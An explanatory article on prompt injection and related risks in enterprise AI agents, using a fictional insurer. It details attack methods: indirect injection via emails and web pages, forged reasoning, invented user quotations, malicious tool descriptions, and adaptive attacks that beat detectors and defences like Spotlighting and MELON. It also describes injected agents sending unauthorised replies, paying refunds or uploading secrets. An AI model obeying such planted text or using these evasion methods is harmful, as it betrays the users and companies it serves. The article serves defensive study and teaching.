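# Prompt injection, data leakage, privilege abuse and malfunction in deployed enterprise AI

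## How companies deploy language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Many companies now connect these models to their mail, document stores and business systems, so that the output can fetch a file, change a record or move money. This connection creates or increases four risks. Text that the model reads can redirect it (prompt injection). Information can reach people who have no right to it (data leakage). Someone can use the system's access for a purpose its owner never approved (privilege abuse). The system can also do damage without an attacker (malfunction).

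Agents raise these risks most sharply. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through software tools and reading the result before choosing again. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares for individual functions were much lower. IT had the highest, at 12 percent of all respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11 percent, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* pointed out.

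These are self-reports, and 654 of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work held C-level posts. "Scaling" means that the respondent judged a project to be past the pilot stage. It does not measure how many agents a company runs or what those agents can access.

### Tokens, weights and context

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed list. A common word is often one token, while a rare surname may take several. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one:

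P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a whole letter or a request to pay someone a refund. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers (typically billions) that the model learned during training, before anyone used it. In an ordinary deployment, the weights stay the same from one customer to the next. If an assistant appears to remember last week's conversation, it is because software stored some text and added it to the model's input.

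The context changes from one run to the next. It is all the text the model receives at one step, and it can hold the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of earlier actions. The harness, the ordinary software around a model, assembles the context and carries out the actions the model requests. It usually labels the parts of the context with special marker tokens, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than, for example, the text of a web page. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and the formula above gives no part of that sequence special authority. In a March post on describing the behaviour of tools, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to other software, wrote that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker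 has embedded in an email or a calendar event.

### From a chat assistant to an agent

Harrow Mutual, a fictional insurer, buys access to a language model and first uses it for a staff chat assistant. An employee pastes in a stiff letter to a policyholder and asks for a kinder version. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines Harrow's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one context. The model produces a reply, and the harness displays it. Nothing further happens unless the employee uses the text.

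The assistant can draw only on its weights and on what the employee pasted. If someone asks how Harrow treats storm damage to garden sheds, a rule that appears in no training data, the assistant may well invent a plausible one. In their guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom attribute such inventions to training. Developers typically train models to produce outputs that resemble material people rated highly, and do much less to train them to detect when a question lies outside their knowledge.

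So Harrow moves on to an assistant that retrieves company documents, a design that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a common version, software splits the company's manuals and files into passages ahead of time, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. When an employee asks about sheds, the software turns the question into a vector q in the same way and scores each passage vector d by the angle between the two:

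similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

In retrieval-augmented generation, search software copies the best-scoring passages into the context along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Some of this text comes from people who are neither the developer nor the user, and the answer can repeat anything the search can reach. Permission checks in the search software determine whether a junior clerk's question can pull up a passage from the board minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends retrieval as a remedy for invented answers, but adds that a system may still fall back on its internal knowledge even when it has retrieved documents, often without any sign of this in the output.

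In a third kind of project, the model can take actions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers these systems but not retrieval-augmented systems or bare models. It describes an agentic architecture as one that takes in instructions, gathers any further context they require from other resources, processes the results, may take some action and returns a response.

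Harrow's agent handles customer support. It has four tools, with which it can read customers' emails, search claims files, issue refunds of up to £200 and send replies. One morning a customer writes that Harrow took her May premium of £64 twice. An ordinary run goes like this:

1. The harness builds a context from Harrow's instructions, the definitions of the four tools and the customer's email.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. This one names the claims search and gives the customer's policy number as its argument.
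3. The harness checks the form of the request, runs the search and adds the customer's file to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a call for a refund of £64. The payment software compares the amount with the £200 limit and pays.
5. The harness adds the confirmation to the context. The model outputs a call that sends the customer a reply, and then a closing message with no tool call in it, which ends the loop.

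The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never interacts directly with the bank or the mail server. A tool call is short. A sample call in the July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) fits in a few lines and uses a tool named "search" to look for "otters".

The payment software enforces Harrow's £200 limit in ordinary code, so a call for £5,000 fails whatever the model outputs. Harrow's other rule, that the agent should refund only money the company took in error, is only a sentence in the context, so it holds only as far as the model's training makes the model follow it.

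A person could check each step. The draft tool specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, so Harrow could still run the agent unattended. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter. It wants human approval before any high-impact action, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. An agent that reads claims files and pays out money goes against that advice, but such agents are not unusual. NIST's staff list customer service among the ways companies are using agents, and the Directorate's guidance includes a similar support agent.

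### What a connector does

Harrow's claims archive, mail system and payment software come from different suppliers, and none was designed to work with language models. A connector is software that links such a system to a model. It lists the available operations, accepts tool calls in an agreed format, performs them and returns the results.

Without a common format, connecting M applications that use models to N business systems takes up to M × N separate integrations, so ten applications and fifty systems could need 500. With a shared standard, each application and each system needs only one, for a total of 60. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) describes this problem as the origin of the protocol. Two Anthropic engineers designed it, and the company released it as open source in November 2024. Other AI providers have since adopted it. By July 2026, developers were downloading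 its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the Model Context Protocol project's own count. Downloads include automated rebuilds and repeat installations, so the count shows that the protocol is common but not how many companies run it.

The protocol divides the work among a host, its clients and a set of servers. In Harrow's case, the host is the agent application, which includes the harness. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, such as the one that provides access to the claims archive. Every tool on a server has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments, and the harness puts these definitions into the context so that the model can choose a tool. A server may tailor the list of tools to the caller's permissions, for example by showing the refund tool only to callers who are allowed to issue refunds.

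Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server. This gives the claims archive some protection from a badly written mail connector. But the host combines the results from all the servers in the model's context, so a sentence that arrived through the mail server can influence a call to the payment server.

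For this reason, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol treat risk as a property of the whole session. They argue that the risk of a tool that searches emails depends on which other tools the agent has. Server authors can attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that a client can safely repeat a call. An untrustworthy server can attach false hints, so the maintainers tell developers to rely on network controls or sandboxing wherever they need a guarantee.

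### How an agent gets access

Even with a connector, an agent needs authorization to read the claims archive. Companies grant this access in several ways, and the method determines whose permissions apply.

Harrow can give the agent a service account, which is a separate identity with its own permissions. Microsoft, whose Entra service manages identities for many companies, describes autonomous agents that run in the background and sign in as themselves. With a service account, the log records that the agent opened the file, but the agent has the same permissions whoever prompted the work.

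An agent that helps a single employee can instead use rights delegated by that employee. When the employee signs in, the application receives an access token, a digital pass unrelated to the tokens of text described above. In Microsoft's version, the application sends this token to a service, which exchanges it for a new one that carries both the agent's identity and the employee's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what the employee is already allowed to open and has consented to let it use. Most such arrangements use OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password. Booth and colleagues name OAuth as the Model Context Protocol's main method for authorising agents.

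The quickest way to give an agent access is to store a secret where the agent can find it. The secret may be an API key (a string that a program sends with each request) or a long-lived access token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, explains that such a secret does not prove who is presenting it, so anybody who obtains a copy can use it. Copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The other two arrangements can also rely on stored secrets, since a service account may sign in with a static key and a delegated token may stay valid for months. Some users give an agent their own password, which NIST says is already common, or run it on their laptop under their own account. The records then attribute the agent's actions to the user.

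Harrow's support agent needs a service account because the customers who write to it have no login to the claims archive. The account lets the agent open every policyholder's file, since any policyholder might write in, but each customer is entitled to see only one. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing such authority.

### Four risks of different kinds

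In Harrow's case, the four risks look like this:

- **Prompt injection:** text in a customer's email makes the agent depart from Harrow's instructions.
- **Data leakage:** the agent's reply carries details of a claim to someone who is not entitled to them.
- **Privilege abuse:** someone uses the agent's access to files or refunds for a purpose that Harrow did not authorise.
- **Malfunction:** the agent harms Harrow or a customer by departing from its intended function, and no attacker caused it to.

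A single incident can fall under several of these four terms at once, because each describes a different aspect of it. Prompt injection is a way into the system. Privilege abuse is a means, the use of access that the agent already has. Data leakage is an outcome, which can follow from an attack or an accident. Malfunction is a cause that by definition involves no attacker.

| Event at Harrow | Prompt injection | Privilege abuse | Data leakage | Malfunction |
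|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email with planted instructions leads the agent to open a stranger's file and send it to the attacker | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Planted instructions lead it to pay £150 to a person with no refund due | yes | yes | no | no |
| An employee who may use the agent for work has it look up a neighbour's claim | no | yes | yes | no |
| The agent confuses two customers with the same surname and sends one the other's medical report | no | no | yes | yes |
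| A payment confirmation arrives late, and the agent issues the same refund again | no | no | no | yes |

The first and fourth events may look identical to the customer whose file was leaked, but they need different repairs. A company that records both only as "data leakage" loses the information it needs to choose the right repair.

An attack on an agent can also begin with a compromised software component instead of text. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier, gives it broad access at start-up and never reviews its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check on every request, and then moves on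 to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker abuses privileges and gains unauthorised access to data without injecting any instructions, so even a filter that caught every malicious email would not stop the attack.

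## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a model's context makes the model depart from the instructions of those authorized to direct it. Researchers first found it in programs that only translated or sorted text, where the worst result was usually a silly answer. Attacks could do more harm once companies gave models access to files and payments.

### From a translation prank to planted emails

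Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first report to 3 May 2022, when Preamble, an AI security company, wrote to OpenAI about GPT-3, a language model that developers could already rent. Preamble had given the model texts to sort into categories and found that a text could change the task. The report stayed private until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) confirms that Jon Cefalu reported the weakness privately in May and Riley Goodside made it public in September.

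Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage told the model to disregard that request and output a taunt, which it did. He then added a warning that the passage might contain directions meant to trick the model, but it output the taunt again. The next day, 12 September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling the attack "prompt injection". A Twitter user had already used the phrase in May, but Willison's post popularised it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that companies were building products in the same way, by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Within days, people had taken over a recruitment firm's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to comment cheerfully on remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote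 work.

In all these cases the person typing was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker doesn't need to use the system directly. They planted instructions in text that a model would read while working for someone else, a method they called indirect prompt injection. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion tools and test applications they had built. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. Greshake and colleagues also described delivering instructions by email, in shared code and in images. They showed that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would succeed.

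*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) draws the usual distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's input and overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in outside material that the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email. A direct attack targets the business that built the application, while an indirect attack can make the application harm an honest user.

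### Whose text, whose authority, what departure

To apply the definition to an incident, an investigator at Harrow would have to establish who wrote the text, what that person had authority to decide, and how the agent departed from its instructions.

The text must come from an attacker, who may be the user or a third party. It can be visible or hidden. An attacker can redirect an agent without phrasing the text as a command, for example by forging a message from the user's manager.

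A person can have authority over some matters and not others. A Harrow customer may tell the support agent which policy she is writing about and ask for a refund, but she may not decide that the refund is due, and she has no authority over another customer's file. A single email can therefore stay within her authority in one sentence and exceed it in the next. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes prompt injection more as a failure to determine which instructions are authoritative than as a way to elicit bad answers.

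The departure is harder to define, because emails are supposed to affect what the agent does. An injection succeeds only if the text causes an action that Harrow's instructions, properly applied to that email, would not have produced. If the agent reads planted text and carries on with its work, someone has attempted an injection but failed.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary lies

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules on what it may produce. In a well-known example, a user asks the model to play a grandmother who used to read out recipes for napalm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, classes this as a jailbreak when the user sends it to a bare model, since there are no instructions from an application or another user to override. The survey counts it as injection when someone makes a support bot recommend a competitor, an output that is harmless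 in itself and breaks only the application's own rules.

Researchers disagree about what separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison's test, from a March 2024 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's objective, which is to hijack the task in injection and to obtain content that a policy forbids in jailbreaking. If a user imitates an application's standing instructions to get a forbidden recipe, the attack is an injection by Willison's test and a jailbreak by the other. NIST's taxonomy of attacks placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024) called a misclassification. An incident can reasonably carry both labels, because injection describes the attack's method and jailbreaking describes its goal.

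The distinction matters to a company buying a filter. Willison warned that a product trained on jailbreaks may stop the napalm request but let through an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email's author has no right to the figures, but the request itself breaks no content policy, and a filter cannot learn to recognize this problem from a collection of shocking requests.

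Deceiving an agent with false facts is also different from prompt injection. It is fraud, and it doesn't redirect the agent. Suppose a customer sends Harrow a doctored bank statement showing that Harrow took her premium twice, and the agent refunds £64. The agent followed Harrow's instruction to refund money taken in error, but on a false premise. An experienced clerk might have paid too. Harrow can address this by checking payments against its own ledger, which would help equally against a clerk's mistakes.

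### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose Harrow's staff look up customers by surname, and a careless programmer builds each command by joining pieces of text:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '` + surname + `'`

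For a customer named Patel, the finished command ends in `surname = 'Patel'`. The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. For O'Brien, the command ends in `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname, tries to read the letters after it as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker who types valid SQL after the apostrophe can get the database to run it.

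A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

In a common implementation, the database works out the structure of the command, one comparison in one table, before it receives the surname. The surname then fills the placeholder as a string of characters, apostrophe included, so a search for O'Brien finds his record. If an attacker enters a command, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. In other implementations, the software that connects to the database marks the apostrophe as an ordinary character before sending it. Either way, nothing in the surname can become part of the command.

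In 2022, Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate inputs, and that attackers could still inject instructions through the data input. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing models. Even if the harness accepts Harrow's instructions and a customer's email separately, both end up in the model's single sequence of tokens. The model has no step that fixes the task before the email is processed, and nothing it has computed from the instructions binds it once the email is there. Harrow's agent also has to understand the email and let it affect which file it opens and how much it refunds, whereas the database only had to compare a surname.

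Marking where untrusted text begins and ends does not restore the separation between instructions and data. A 2023 training course presented with OpenAI advised developers to put untrusted text between delimiters, such as a row of special punctuation marks. Willison defeated this without altering the delimiters. His text included what looked like a finished summary, followed by a new request, and the model apparently treated the original task as complete.

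In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* as official advice. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in it that the name "prompt injection" misleads experienced engineers. They recognise the confusion of data with instructions from SQL injection and expect a similar fix. But a database treats commands and stored data as different things, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour instructions, or highlighting which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

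### How a model infers who is speaking

The harness correctly labels a stranger's email as a tool result, but models can still obey instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hypothesize that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and gives the text the authority of the speaker it sounds like.

They tested this with an attack that should work only if the model mistakes the source. Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, and training teaches them to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues had a second model write counterfeit reasoning in the target's style and add it to a harmful request. They sent 313 such requests to six OpenAI models released in 2025. In a separate test, an agent had to summarise a web page and could also run commands on a computer holding a file of secrets.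 The page contained planted text telling the agent to upload the file, with or without counterfeit reasoning. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Target | Without forged reasoning | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Chat: three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent summarising a web page | 0–2%, except 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

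The quality of the argument hardly affected the success rate. Forgeries that justified a request by the colour of the user's shirt succeeded 60 percent of the time, against 63 percent for plausible ones. A model that had identified the text as an outsider's would presumably have distinguished between the two. Style had a much larger effect, and success fell from 61 percent to 10 percent when another model reworded the forgeries to make the same argument without sounding like the target's own reasoning.

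Ye and colleagues then looked inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state (hₜ for token t). The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hₜ and estimates the probability of each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool. They called one of these probabilities "Userness":

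Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

A probe like this trained on ordinary conversations might have learned to recognise either the label or the style of writing, because text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user. The researchers therefore took passages of neutral web text and wrapped each one in all five labels in turn. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only what the labels did to the hidden states.

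The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. The probability it gave the model's reasoning passages of being reasoning averaged 85 percent. That figure was 83 percent when they removed every label and 85 percent when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. With everything labelled as user text, the Userness of those passages was 2 percent. A larger test on four models more closely resembled an agent reading email. The researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool results. Average Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent, depending on the model.

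The probe could also predict which attacks would work. The researchers put one fixed command to upload a file into 212 different framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command's Userness was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The relation held even among framings that claimed the same role, so the probe had detected more than whether a particular claim was present.

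This is good evidence that style can override labels, but Ye and colleagues overstate the point when they write that the boundary "does not exist" inside the model. Labels had some effect in their own data. On one model, relabelling user text as a tool result lowered its Userness from 99.7 to 87.6 percent and raised the probability of the tool role from zero to 9.3 percent. The reworded forgeries may also have differed from the originals in more than style. The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion weights. They can detect a role only if the model represents it in a fairly simple geometric way. Nobody has published probe results for the larger commercial models, so for those the explanation rests on how they behave under attack.

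In August, Willison (2026) described further behavioural evidence from research on the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers' software. An attacker could get a model to reason about stealing data and then feed the encrypted passage to another model, which was much more likely to follow an instruction it found there. The passage was genuine model reasoning from a different session, and the receiving model treated it like its own. The providers have since blocked the technique.

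### Hidden text in a CV

In David C's standard example of indirect injection, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in white type to approve him. This clearly meets the definition because the applicant wrote the instruction, only the employer may decide how to score applications, and the model stops applying the employer's criteria.

The same line would still be an injection if it were in bold at the top of the page instead of in white type. If the applicant instead hid a list of qualifications he does not have, that would be deception rather than injection, because the model would still be applying the employer's criteria, but to false information. A recruiter who found either kind of hidden text would probably reject the CV.

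### A supplier who wants a reply by Friday

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to defining prompt injection as instructions in data because the definition would cover ordinary requests. A supplier's email that says "Please reply by Friday" contains an instruction, but that alone doesn't make it an attack. Agents routinely process such requests, and whether an agent should answer one depends on what its user has delegated.

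One test of this sent a simulated assistant 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authorization to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, it replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authorization and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four points, so most of the unwanted replies would have gone out without it.

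Two commercial-style filters could not tell emails that claimed authorization from neutral versions either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how often each filter ranked a random email claiming authorization as more suspicious than a random neutral one. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The filters saw only the email, not the user's instructions.

When an innocent supplier's request leads an agent to reply without permission, the fault is a malfunction under the definition, because there was no attack. The same request would be an injection if an attacker sent it to get that reply, perhaps to learn whether an agent is reading the mailbox. Someone studying the model's behaviour may see no reason to separate the two events, because the model failed in the same way, but an incident investigator needs to know whether there is an attacker to look for.

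### A false document with no instructions in it

The doctored bank statement contained a false claim about the world, but a document can also contain a false claim about authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The added claim is worded as a statement of fact, but if the agent believes it, the sender has in effect approved their own payment.

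Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would count the fake approval as prompt injection. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. Each norm specifies a sender, a receiver, a subject, a type of information and a condition under which the flow is allowed. They extend the theory from information to actions, and treat an injection as an attempt to pass off a false value for one of these five elements. For example, the fake approval misstates the condition, and a message disguised as one from the developer misstates the sender.

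A forged message from the user is the clearest case on either account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them based on the results, in up to 15 rounds. The user had not authorised any reply. The attacks succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, against 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant had recognised the plain version of the claim as coming from a third party, but it treated the invented quotation as the user's own words, as Ye and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. This is prompt injection, whatever form the sentences took, because the attacker's text posed as an instruction from a principal.

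The claimed approval from the department head is harder to classify. If Harrow's instructions require an entry in the approvals system, an agent that pays on the sender's word has departed from them, and the email has injected a permission. If they require only that a manager has approved the refund, the agent has followed them but been deceived. Instructions are often vague about what proof of approval is needed. The definition then gives no firm answer, and Harrow first needs to write a clearer rule.

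### A malicious tool description

The tool descriptions in an agent's context come from whoever runs the server. A dishonest supplier of a calendar tool could add a sentence to its description telling the agent to copy customer details into each appointment. That sentence would be in the context from the start of the session, even if the agent never used the calendar.

Engineers tend to see tool definitions as part of their own configuration. *SoK* generally ranks tool schemas as equal in trustworthiness to the developer's prompt, but makes an exception for descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol. That exception makes sense because an outside party may have written those descriptions. When Harrow connected the calendar, it allowed the calendar's supplier to explain what the tool does and how to call it, but not to decide where customer details should go. The planted sentence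 exceeds the supplier's authority, and if the agent obeys it, the result is an injection.

Less blatant wording is open to dispute. A description might tell the agent to check the calendar before promising any customer a call, which affects how it uses the mail tool. That could be sensible advice or an attempt to draw more traffic and data to the supplier. Harrow would have to specify how much a supplier's guidance may affect the agent's use of other tools, and few companies are likely to have written that down.

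### A user who pastes in hostile text

Greshake and colleagues described a web page that adds a hidden prompt to whatever a visitor copies from it. An employee might copy a paragraph from such a page, paste it into the staff chat assistant and ask for a summary without noticing the extra lines. If the model then follows the attacker's lines instead of the employee's request, this is prompt injection.

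It is less clear whether this injection is direct or indirect. Injections are usually classified by channel, which makes this one direct because the text came through the user's own message. But the employee is the victim, as in an indirect attack. The injection would also defeat a model that followed labels perfectly, because the harness labelled the entire message as the user's and only the employee could have said which lines were hers.

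Greshake and colleagues mention a variant in which the attacker persuades people to try a prompt in a language they cannot read by promising an amusing answer. These users know that they are submitting an instruction, but not what it means. A person who understands a stranger's prompt and sends it has adopted it as her own. Someone who cannot read the prompt has agreed to very little, though it is also hard to say that the model has defied her by following it.

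## Whether prompt injection can be prevented in the model

Developers try to stop prompt injection by marking text the model should not obey, training the model to ignore planted instructions, or screening text before the model acts on it. These defences have improved greatly since 2024, but some of the people closest to the problem, including David C of the NCSC, doubt they will ever be complete. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

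### The argument that prevention stays incomplete

The reasoning has five steps:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.
3. Training can teach the model a boundary, but a learned boundary is statistical. It makes the model less likely to obey planted text without ruling it out.
4. An attacker who can adapt will search for texts on which the learned boundary fails.
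5. Prevention inside the model therefore stays incomplete.

Current models take in instructions and data as one sequence with no enforced boundary between them, as the comparison with SQL injection showed. Someone may one day build a model that keeps the two apart.

It would hardly matter that the boundary is statistical if failures were rare enough for every possible text. Let p(x) be the probability that an agent obeys a planted text x. A test with a fixed set of attacks estimates the average of p(x) over that set, but an attacker needs only one text for which p(x) is high. Training can bring the average close to zero and still leave p(x) high for some untested texts.

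Whether attackers can find them has to be tested by experiment, and depends on how many attempts the attackers get and what they learn from each. The argument supports only the conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee a model against injection. It can't be used to predict how often attacks will succeed. It also applies only to the model, and Harrow's £200 limit would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the model's output. David C advises companies to treat a model as "inherently confusable" and to avoid using one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

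### How the defences work

The simplest defence marks untrusted text. In Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, the harness separates trusted and untrusted text with special markers, and the prompt specifies which text the model should follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the input ends with a legitimate instruction. Both are easy to apply because they don't require access to the model's weights. David C says that marking can make injection harder, but does not consider it a barrier.

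Another approach is to change the model's weights by training it to follow the user when a web page or email contradicts them. Developers write examples of such conflicts, and with enough examples the model learns a ranking of sources, often called an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer usually outranks the user and the user outranks a tool result. This training requires attacks to train against, and OpenAI has automated their production. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacking model to find weaknesses and fix them before it releases a model widely.

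Detectors are separate classifiers that read the text going into or coming out of a model. A typical detector is a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each text, and the harness blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers. If Harrow received 2,000 emails a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, about 20 customers a day would wait for a person to read their message. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

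A few defences detect planted instructions by checking whether a model follows them. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the user's request cannot have caused it, so MELON attributes the call to planted text. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it.

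### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

Most published comparisons of these defences use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email and calendars, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in the body of an email.

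After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents less than 25 percent of the time, and adding a detector cut this to 8 percent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often obeyed the planted text but failed to complete the attacker's task, so their low attack success rates partly reflected incompetence. Even without an attack, every model solved fewer than 66 percent of the ordinary tasks. AgentDojo has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that it has more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

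Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, since it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. Many developers of defences nevertheless tested them only on attacks that were already public. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for the attacker, and designed attacks with each defence in mind. Ten of the 12 dealt wholly or mainly with prompt injection, and the main results for seven of these were:

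| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks text by source | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detectors | above 90% |
| PIGuard | detector | 71% |

By contrast, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign let through a reported 2 percent.

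The other three were StruQ, Data Sentinel and MELON. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, and Nasr and colleagues' attack beat it in every case they tried. Against Data Sentinel, they switched the model to a different task and still got over 80 percent accuracy on that task, about what an undefended model would give. Against MELON, 76 percent of attacks succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing of its design. With that knowledge, 95 percent succeeded, because the attacker could add an instruction for any system that was only summarising to ignore the planted text. MELON's second run, which only summarises, then showed no sign of the attack.

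Most of these tests used an automated attacker. A language model proposed variants of a planted text, a program tried them on the defended agent and scored the results, and the model then wrote new variants of the best ones. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office instructions, presenting the attacker's task as a validation step that had to come before the user's request, or as a record-keeping rule. A detector can hardly flag such sentences without also flagging real company policies.

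The attackers had ample computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score after each try. A stranger writing to Harrow would have neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. Because they followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines Spotlighting with a detection product called Prompt Shields.

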